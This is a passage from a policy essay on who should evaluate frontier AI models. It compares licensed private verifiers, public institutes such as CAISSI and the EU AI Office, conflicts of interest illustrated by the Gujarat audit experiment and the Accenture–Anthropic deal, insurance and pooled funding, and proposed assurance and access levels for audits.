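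Volokh also challenges Dorfman and Harel on independent agencies, such as election commissions, which are designed so that politicians cannot direct them. Dorfman and Harel treat these agencies as public because their freedom exists only to serve the public interest, whereas a contractor has a right to its freedom. Volokh finds little practical difference. A government can let a contract expire, but it has to change the law to rein in an independent agency. I think Volokh's argument is stronger, though it doesn't support the case for a private body that holds its power permanently.

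Administrative law scholar Jody Freeman made the constructive version of this argument in *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003). In return for money or permission, the government can require private bodies to accept duties that normally bind officials, such as giving reasons, opening their records and hearing people before deciding against them. Freeman calls this "publicization", a term that *Infusing Public Law into Privatized Welfare* (2024) also uses for applying public-law norms to privatized services. Volokh gives the example of American private prisons, whose inmates have the same constitutional rights as those in public prisons.

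Freeman's approach suits a licensed verifier well. Calder needs a licence, so the government can require it to publish its methods, explain its findings, and give developers and injured people a way to challenge them. The government could also forbid Calder to weigh benefits against risks and tell it to report the evidence to an official instead. That would answer much of Cordelli's objection, although Calder would still have its own reasons for reading the evidence generously.

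The approach is much less useful for METR or Apollo, because their contracts are with developers. Developers negotiate to protect their own secrets and reputations, and no one in the negotiations represents the public. Terms that serve the public, such as METR's right to comment on redactions, would become permanent only if a legislature required them.

### A standard for bodies that are not states

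In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization have a right to rule, given that no world electorate chose them. They define ruling as issuing rules and attaching penalties to disobedience or rewards to compliance. They look for a standard that such a body could meet without being fully democratic or perfectly just.

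Their standard has three substantive parts:

1. The institution does not persistently violate basic human rights.
2. It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better without excessive costs of transition.
3. It has integrity, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its stated goals and procedures.

Democratic states must also continue to consent to the institution, and outsiders must have enough reliable information to judge it and to challenge the terms on which it is held accountable.

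METR issues no rules and penalises nobody, so it does not rule in this sense and needs to meet only a modest version of the standard. It does fairly well on integrity, since its head publicly corrected people who mistook its early work for an audit. It is weakest on information, because of Anthropic's redactions in November.

Calder does rule, at least a little, because losing its certificate costs a developer money. A licence from an elected government would supply the democratic consent, but Calder must also beat the alternatives, which include a public agency running the same tests as well as no tests at all. That could be hard in a country with a capable public institute. Calder could pass easily in a country whose institute has little money and no power, but the government could then justify private oversight by withholding money and power from its own institute.

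### What American law reserves for officials

American law draws much the same line as the philosophers do between work the government must do itself and work it can delegate. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The definition covers decisions that significantly affect people's life, liberty or property. It normally excludes gathering information for officials and advising them.

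The rule governs work that federal agencies contract out, so it would not stop a developer from hiring a verifier. It would apply if the Commerce Department hired a consultancy to help it choose verifiers. The consultants could examine the applications and recommend some, but a federal employee would have to decide who got a licence.

The Constitution limits Congress's power to delegate regulation to private companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of most miners, and then bound the rest of the industry to the result. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power over companies to their competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a later law under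 which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. A private non-profit estimates how much money the programme needs each quarter. A lower court had objected that the FCC approved these estimates as a matter of routine. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that there was no unlawful delegation, because the non-profit only advises the FCC, which makes the decision.

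A dispute over horse racing tested how much power a private body can have beyond giving advice. In 2020 Congress let a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could check only whether the rules were consistent with the statute. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this gave the FTC too little control, so Congress gave the FTC the power to change the rules.

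In 2024 the same court accepted the amended rule-making but rejected the enforcement powers. The Authority could search premises, bring charges and impose fines, and the FTC could review these actions only afterwards. Two other appeals courts upheld the whole scheme, partly because the FTC could use its rule-making power to restrain enforcement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider their decisions in light of *Consumers' Research*.

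A case about stockbrokers is a closer parallel to blocking an AI product. FINRA, a private body that supervises American brokers, tried to expel a firm called Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024, an appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not do so before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision, because an expelled firm might go out of business before a later review could help. A small developer that loses the right to sell its only model would be in a similar position.

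### What a statute must leave to the agency

These cases suggest how Congress could safely divide the work between an agency and private verifiers. The agency should keep four powers:

1. **The standard.** Verifiers may propose safety requirements, but the agency must be able to reject or rewrite them.
2. **Licences.** Officials decide who may verify, and when to suspend or revoke a licence.
3. **Exclusion from the market.** If a developer cannot sell a model without a certificate, the agency must be able to review a refusal before it takes effect.
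4. **Coercion.** A verifier may investigate and recommend a penalty, but an official should approve any forced search, fine or order to withdraw a model.

The FRONTIER Act fits this division well because it leaves licensing and suspension to the Commerce Department. The private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's original proposal, who can impose rules and fines, would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge unless an agency could review their decisions first. Those regulators also rely on contracts with their clients, and a court might question how voluntary a contract is when the law requires every company to sign one.

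None of this restricts an evaluator such as METR, which has no delegated power. State laws have to satisfy state constitutions, and some state courts apply their own limits on private delegation.

*Consumers' Research* also shows that the law may require little in practice. An agency can usually accept a private body's figures as long as it has the authority to change them. Cordelli would require more, since an agency whose staff cannot understand a verifier's report makes the final decision only formally.

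### What public overseers can compel

Of the three best-known public overseers of frontier AI, only the European Union's AI Office has strong legal powers over developers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission, acting through the Office, enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

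The Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States. The AI Act gives the Office authority over developers but does not make it independent of the commissioners. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and tests models by agreement with their developers. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the institute lacks direct regulatory powers but has influence across government, including through the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5, and it had no legal power to require a proper test.

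The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported at the time of the first renaming that the centre would keep most of its duties, such as evaluating models and working with companies on voluntary standards and agreements. No law requires developers to follow its advice.

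| Body | Access to models | Power over developers | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | By legal demand | Can require changes, restrict or recall models, and seek fines | Part of the European Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | None of its own | Part of a government department |
| CAISSI | By agreement | None of its own | Part of the Commerce Department, with staff reporting informally to the White House |

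Other parts of the US government can still act forcefully. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. Officials made the decision, so it was public in the formal sense, but it came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government's own experts at CAISI seem to have tested the technology days before the block, but Transformer reports that their evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

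### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI's recent history is the best evidence that a public body can lack independence too. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

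On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

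The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published on 8 November, also reported that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. Burns's successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute was temporarily running the centre.

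Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The British institute's links to the prime minister's office seem to have increased its influence, which gives some support to the second view. The anonymous reports do not show that anyone has changed a finding. It is more worrying that CAISSI no longer publishes, because a tester that works near politicians can still be useful to the public if people can read its results.

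Dorfman and Harel think officials act in the public's name only if elected politicians can guide them. This is awkward for their theory, because staff who report to the White House meet that condition better than staff at an insulated agency would. Their exception for independent agencies would allow Congress to protect CAISSI, but wouldn't require it. Cordelli's theory handles the case better because she wants political direction, but also a professional ethic that can resist short-term partisan pressure, and boards on which randomly chosen members of the public can veto regulations.

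Public status did make the centre answerable to Congress in a way that METR is not. Congress controls the centre's budget and could pass a law requiring it to publish. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. But this accountability depends on Congress using its powers, and the centre was still not publishing in November. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would write CAISSI's duties into law. That would make it harder for an administration to sideline the centre, though a president could still choose a compliant director.

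### Money, skill and speed

The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, including a government loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a "very large" developer is a thousand times the AP's figure for CAISSI.

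The difference shows in AI companies' safety reports. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none that CAISSI did. Companies choose what to include, so the reports are an imperfect measure of either body's work. But they show that a public institute can find problems in frontier models if a government funds it. Hadfield and Clark's doubt that governments can hire enough leading engineers is therefore too general. Even CAISSI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center before joining the government.

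Cordelli warns that outsourcing can worsen a government's shortage of expertise. A government hires outsiders because it lacks skill, its remaining experts follow the work to the private sector, and it then has to hire more outsiders to supervise the first ones. The same could easily happen in AI oversight, because licensed verifiers would recruit from the same small group of people as CAISSI and could probably pay them more.

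Private evaluators do move faster than regulators, as METR's quick arrival at Anthropic showed. The AI Office's powers over developers began two years after the AI Act entered into force. Private bodies can also try a new method without waiting for a rule, which matters for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even when they only book a flight. Because agents act in many steps, a test that checks only the final booking can miss a serious mistake along the way.

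But most of the delay in public oversight comes before a government has any powers. Once it has them, it can act faster than any evaluator's contract allows, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos and Fable. In that case, though, the department ignored the government's own testers, and doing so makes a quick decision not much better than a slow one.

The AI Act's provision for independent experts offers a way to combine private evaluation with public authority. The AI Office can appoint a private evaluator, legally require the developer to give it access, and then use the results to decide for itself what the developer must do. The developer cannot withdraw that access, and the public can take the AI Office to court over its decision.

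## Can an overseer be independent of the company it checks?

If the AI Office appoints a private evaluator under the AI Act, the developer must give it access. But the evaluator may have worked for the developer last year and may hope to do so again, so it could still have reasons to be lenient. An evaluator is independent if it would report the same findings whether or not they pleased the developer. Outsiders can rarely observe this because they don't know what the evaluator left out, so they have to look at what it could lose by displeasing the developer.

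### Four kinds of dependence

An evaluator can lack independence because it relies on a developer for money, access or future business, or because the two share staff and outlook. Financial dependence is the easiest to see, since a small evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would struggle to survive without that developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that evaluators who used to work at AI companies may still hold shares they can't yet sell.

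An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company still needs the company to give it access to models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, and then got only four days. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

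Direct evidence shows that the need for access affects what evaluators write. METR took no payment for investigating the break-in at Hugging Face with Redwood Research, another non-profit. Both stand by their findings, but they told Reuters that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Other evaluators probably feel the same pressure, though few would admit it.

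The prospect of future business can influence an evaluator even when the fee for its current work is fixed. The developer may offer another contract next year or buy something else from the same firm. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

Shared staff and outlook are the hardest to regulate, because people who know enough to examine a frontier model have usually worked with the people who build them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed with developers'. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. An evaluator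 may be reluctant to write a damaging report about a friend's employer. People with similar training may also miss the same problems, even if they have no wish to please anyone.

### Why a verifier might pass an unsafe developer

Suppose Calder, the imaginary verifier, finds that its client Orrery has inadequate safeguards. If Calder says so, there is a 50% chance that Orrery will hire someone else, which would cost Calder $10 million in future fees. If Calder passes Orrery anyway, there is a 5% chance that the government will find out and impose a $40 million penalty. On average, reporting the problem would cost Calder $5 million, and passing Orrery would cost it $2 million.

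| Who picks the verifier | Average cost of an adverse report | Average cost of a wrongful pass | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orrery | 50% × $10 million = $5 million | 5% × $40 million = $2 million | Pass Orrery |
| A public body, at random | $0 | 5% × $40 million = $2 million | Report the fault |

Calder is $3 million better off if it passes Orrery. The government could change this by raising the chance of detection above 12.5% or the penalty above $100 million, but a small verifier might go bankrupt before it paid that much. Random assignment is simpler. If a public body chooses Calder's clients by lot, Orrery can't punish an adverse report by taking its business elsewhere, and a penalty of $40 million is enough.

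Random assignment works only if Orrery has no other way to reward Calder. If an adverse report would also lose Calder a separate consulting contract of the same value, with the same probability, the report again has an expected cost of $5 million. Random assignment also makes failing everyone Calder's safest course, because an adverse report no longer costs it anything. The government therefore has to penalise false alarms as well as missed problems.

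Real evaluators care about more than money, and many would report the fault anyway. But they would then lose clients to more lenient competitors, so evaluation could become more lenient across the market even if nobody were dishonest.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants in the experiment to a new system.

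The new system changed three things:

1. **Selection.** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. **Pay.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant. In the second year, they could also earn more for accurate reports.
3. **Checking.** Engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.

The researchers had engineers repeat measurements under the old system too, so they could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors invented them.

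Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time told the truth more often at the plants under the new rules, so the difference came from the rules and not from the auditors' characters. Emissions at those plants also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants differ from one another), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

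The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment supports the reform as a package but can't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment might not have worked without the new pay and the repeat measurements. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish plants, since honest reports alone don't reduce emissions.

### What carries over to AI

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois law and the EU's Code of Practice, developers choose and pay the people who check them, much as in Gujarat's old system. The experiment is good evidence that this arrangement can corrupt an entire profession and that changing the incentives can repair much of the damage within two years. It also suggests that governments should pay to repeat some of the evaluators' work, which none of the current AI laws requires.

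The repeat measurements will be harder to copy in AI oversight. An engineer can return to the same chimney, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit. AI evaluators have few agreed limits, and two competent teams may reach different conclusions about the same model. A second team can still repeat a narrow test, such as how often a given set of attacks defeats a safeguard, but it would have much more trouble repeating a judgement that a company manages its risks well.

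Random assignment also needs many companies and many auditors who can replace one another. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and their evaluators specialise. SecureBio, for example, can't take over Apollo's work on scheming. Developers worried about their secrets would also object. The ban they discussed in October on working at two companies at once would leave even fewer people to assign. A public body could probably still assign evaluators at random within one speciality, such as cybersecurity, where more firms are qualified.

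### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Koivula and Tlaie recommend Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜVs, as a model for AI. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 local entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV. TÜVs now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, is responsible for one of the best-known failures of paid certification.

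Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, hired TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants under EU law. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland reviewed the design documents and visited the factory to check its quality controls, but it announced the visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

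The courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. In a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to investigate only if they had evidence that something was wrong. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim. In France, the Court of Cassation overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent because it had not checked PIP's purchases of raw materials. A check would have shown that PIP was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made.

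None of these courts found that TÜV Rheinland deliberately passed PIP to keep its fees, and the company has always maintained that PIP deceived it. So the case doesn't prove that the fees corrupted the certifier. But a certifier that depends on its client has little reason to look harder than the rules require, and here the rules required very little. The French ruling also came 11 years after the fraud was discovered, and managers worry much less about a penalty that distant than about a client who might leave within months.

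EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to make at least one unannounced visit every five years. Evaluators embedded at an AI developer could do better, because the developer can't easily stage its conduct for people who are in the office every day. Their presence helps only if they can look at records without asking in advance.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, argues that licensed verifiers have a basic flaw because developers would typically select and pay them. It proposes that the law instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own capital.

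Suppose an insurer covers Orrery for up to $1 billion a year. It believes the chance of having to pay the full amount is 1%, but it has overlooked a weakness that makes the true chance 2%. The mistake costs it an average of $10 million a year, even if no official notices. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to send in good inspectors, charge more for poor safeguards, and refuse cover until Orrery fixes them. It also has a reason not to exaggerate the risk, since a competitor with a more accurate estimate could offer Orrery a lower price. Without insurers, a government would need repeat inspections and penalties to discourage both underestimating and exaggerating risk. Insurers have maintained this balance for boilers and buildings for more than a century.

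The argument weakens when the harm is much larger than the policy. Imagine a precaution that costs Orrery $20 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It is well worth having:

- society saves 0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million a year on average;
- the insurer saves 0.1% × $1 billion = $1 million a year on average.

The insurer would offer a discount of at most $1 million, and Orrery would not spend $20 million to get it. Raising the limit to $50 billion would justify a large enough discount, but few insurers could pay such a claim, and one disaster might produce claims against several developers at once. Insurers' incentives are therefore weakest for the harms that worry governments most.

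Insurers also need data on past losses, which they have for common events like house fires but not for AI catastrophes. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, an even more basic problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether customers have the safety controls they claim. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers there learned to set prices without building the means to check customers' security and make them improve it. The CSIS analysis is mainly about businesses that use AI. Frontier developers are few enough for an insurer to inspect each one, though it would have to hire inspectors from the same small group of people as everyone else.

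Finally, liability insurance pays only what the developer legally owes. If victims can't prove which model helped an attacker, or if a court decides that the developer took reasonable care, the insurer loses nothing by ignoring the danger. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want clear liability laws alongside insurance. Some supporters of private verification want legislatures to protect verified developers from lawsuits, but that would give insurers less reason to be strict.

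Insurance is probably most useful for ordinary losses, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's records, because these are frequent enough for insurers to count and small enough for them to cover. A market for this work is already forming. Avani Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells such services. Her *Schellman CEO* (2026) describes a new product that combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. For catastrophes, insurers' inspections could usefully supplement those of other overseers, but a government that relied on insurers alone would leave most of the risk with the public.

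### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced in December that they were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that no organisation has a larger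 deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture.

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate Claude, Accenture pays Anthropic to use it, and Accenture's clients pay Accenture for help installing it. The client relationships are the most worrying, because if Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture's salespeople would have to explain the report to the companies they had persuaded to adopt it. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest as Enron's auditor.

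Some facts make this less worrying. Anthropic would not want to offend one of its biggest customers by pressuring its evaluators, and Accenture needs the products it recommends to work. Accenture can also sell other companies' models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI only days before the one with Anthropic. The evaluation agreement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. These other deals make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but give it a commercial interest in several of the companies it evaluates.

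Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Yet NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. Anthropic was more open about the payment. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is funding the work directly because it is urgent, but that the company thinks pooled or government money should fund it in the long term.

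### The evaluators' open letter

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an association of twelve research organisations. Reuters counted more than 200 signatories by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI. The letter welcomes embedded evaluation and sets three minimum conditions for an evaluator's finances:

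1. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern it.
2. It has no other significant commercial business with them.
3. It accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture fails the second condition, since its joint business group and 30,000 trained staff seem significant. The White House Accord would still allow the appointment. Desai points out that the Accord requires an independent auditor but doesn't define independence or include rules for handling conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a developer's safety controls and then assess whether they work.

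The letter's conditions are incomplete too. Calder would meet all three if it had no owner, sold nothing else to Orrery and charged the same fee for a pass as for a failure. It would still expect to lose $5 million by reporting the fault, because Orrery could hire another evaluator the following year. The signatories also want companies to embed several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. This would help, since a lenient report looks bad beside a strict one.

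Some critics doubt that the signatories are themselves independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the staff and funders that the Forum's members share with one another and with the AI industry. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce, and the head of another evaluator used to advise OpenAI on policy. Many of the organisations have also grown with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried that AI could wipe out humanity.

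*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independence. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's employment check misses people who recently left a developer or are waiting for a job offer from one, and that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 also can't stop a developer from using future access as a reward. In his example, a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father, an investor in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

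These are real gaps, and a rule against negotiating for a job with a company under evaluation would be easy to add. But Bak-Coleman goes too far when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured". Shared funders and old jobs are reasons to look closely at a report, but they don't show that any finding in it is wrong. They may not even bias evaluators in the developer's favour. Evaluators whose donors fear a catastrophe have a reason to find evidence of danger, and may pay too little attention to more ordinary harms. The disclosures that AEF-1 requires have also been useful, since the public learned from one how little time SecureBio had with Astra.

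### METR's donors

METR tries to avoid depending on developers for money by accepting no payment for assessing risks. It is funded by donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals, but refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Miles Brundage founded to promote audits, is less strict. Fortune (2026) reports that it has received money from employees of these companies, as long as they are not executives. Its funders also include an AI insurance company, which could gain if audits became common.

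On 14 August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. An organisation with that much money can turn down a bad agreement and still pay its staff. By comparison, $1 billion each over five years is $200 million a year for Anthropic and the same for Accenture. Philanthropy alone may therefore not keep up if many developers want evaluators.

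METR's independence from developers is still incomplete. It uses large amounts of free computing power from the companies it assesses and needs their permission to see unreleased models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR's ban on donations covers employees but does not mention investors, so his criticism about investors has not been fully answered. METR could answer it by publishing its large donors' stakes in AI companies.

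### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be about $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest companies at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set the qualifications for evaluators and move them to a different company after a fixed period. It would also give them a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

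| Dependence | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | An evaluator paid by the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Anthropic pays it directly | Donors pay; developers supply free computing | The fund pays |
| Access | Anthropic decides | Anthropic decides | The developer decides, unless a law requires access |
| Future business | Large commercial partnership | No payment for risk assessments | The fund decides on future evaluations; consulting needs a separate ban |
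| Shared staff and outlook | About 30,000 staff due to train on Claude | Shared offices and personal ties | Probably similar to METR's |

The fund would do for AI roughly what the central pool did in Gujarat. It would work best if it also repeated some evaluations and paid more for accuracy, since the experiment tested these measures together. Total spending on AI development would be a fairer basis for the levy than capital spending, because a developer that rents computers from a cloud company spends much less on equipment than one that builds data centres.

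Control of the fund is a more serious problem. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money and bring the founding members together. The Forum is the developers' own association, so the companies under evaluation would help create the body that chooses their evaluators. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked its evaluator could stop paying. A law could make contributions compulsory, keep developers off the panel that selects evaluators, and give those evaluators a right of access, which pooled funding cannot secure.

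Governments could also pay evaluators. METR already earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems. An evaluator that relied on such contracts would have less reason to please developers but more reason to please the government. The recent history of the US government's testing centre shows that governments can also prefer a tester to keep quiet.

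## How much outside evaluators can establish

An evaluator that no developer can pressure may still reach the wrong conclusion. It may lack important evidence, and the developer could help by sharing more. It may also have to guess because nobody knows how to test for the danger, even if it has access to all the company's files.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's unverified claims.

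| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company tells it | Mostly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
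| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions about the company's systems and processes | Firmer conclusions about the whole company, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

At higher levels, an auditor needs to see more of the model's inner workings, the training process, the company's use of computing power and its internal decisions. It also needs to interview staff. Even then, its findings may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. They would combine occasional deep audits with reviews after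 major releases or incidents, and with automated monitoring in between.

An auditor also has to look beyond the model. A filter may block every dangerous request from the public while the company's own staff use the same model without it. An auditor who tested only the filter would miss this and misjudge the company.

Even AAL-4 would establish only that the company was honest, not that it was right about its own models. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would carry out such audits, so they stand to benefit if the field grows. But they admit that the top half of their scale is out of reach.

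### Three levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at tests of a single model. A developer can give an evaluator access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also reveals some of the model's inner workings, such as log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is complete and lets the evaluator train the model further.

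| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues think their three levels of access match three standards the Code mentions: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. If they are right, a developer can meet the "best practice" standard with black-box access alone.

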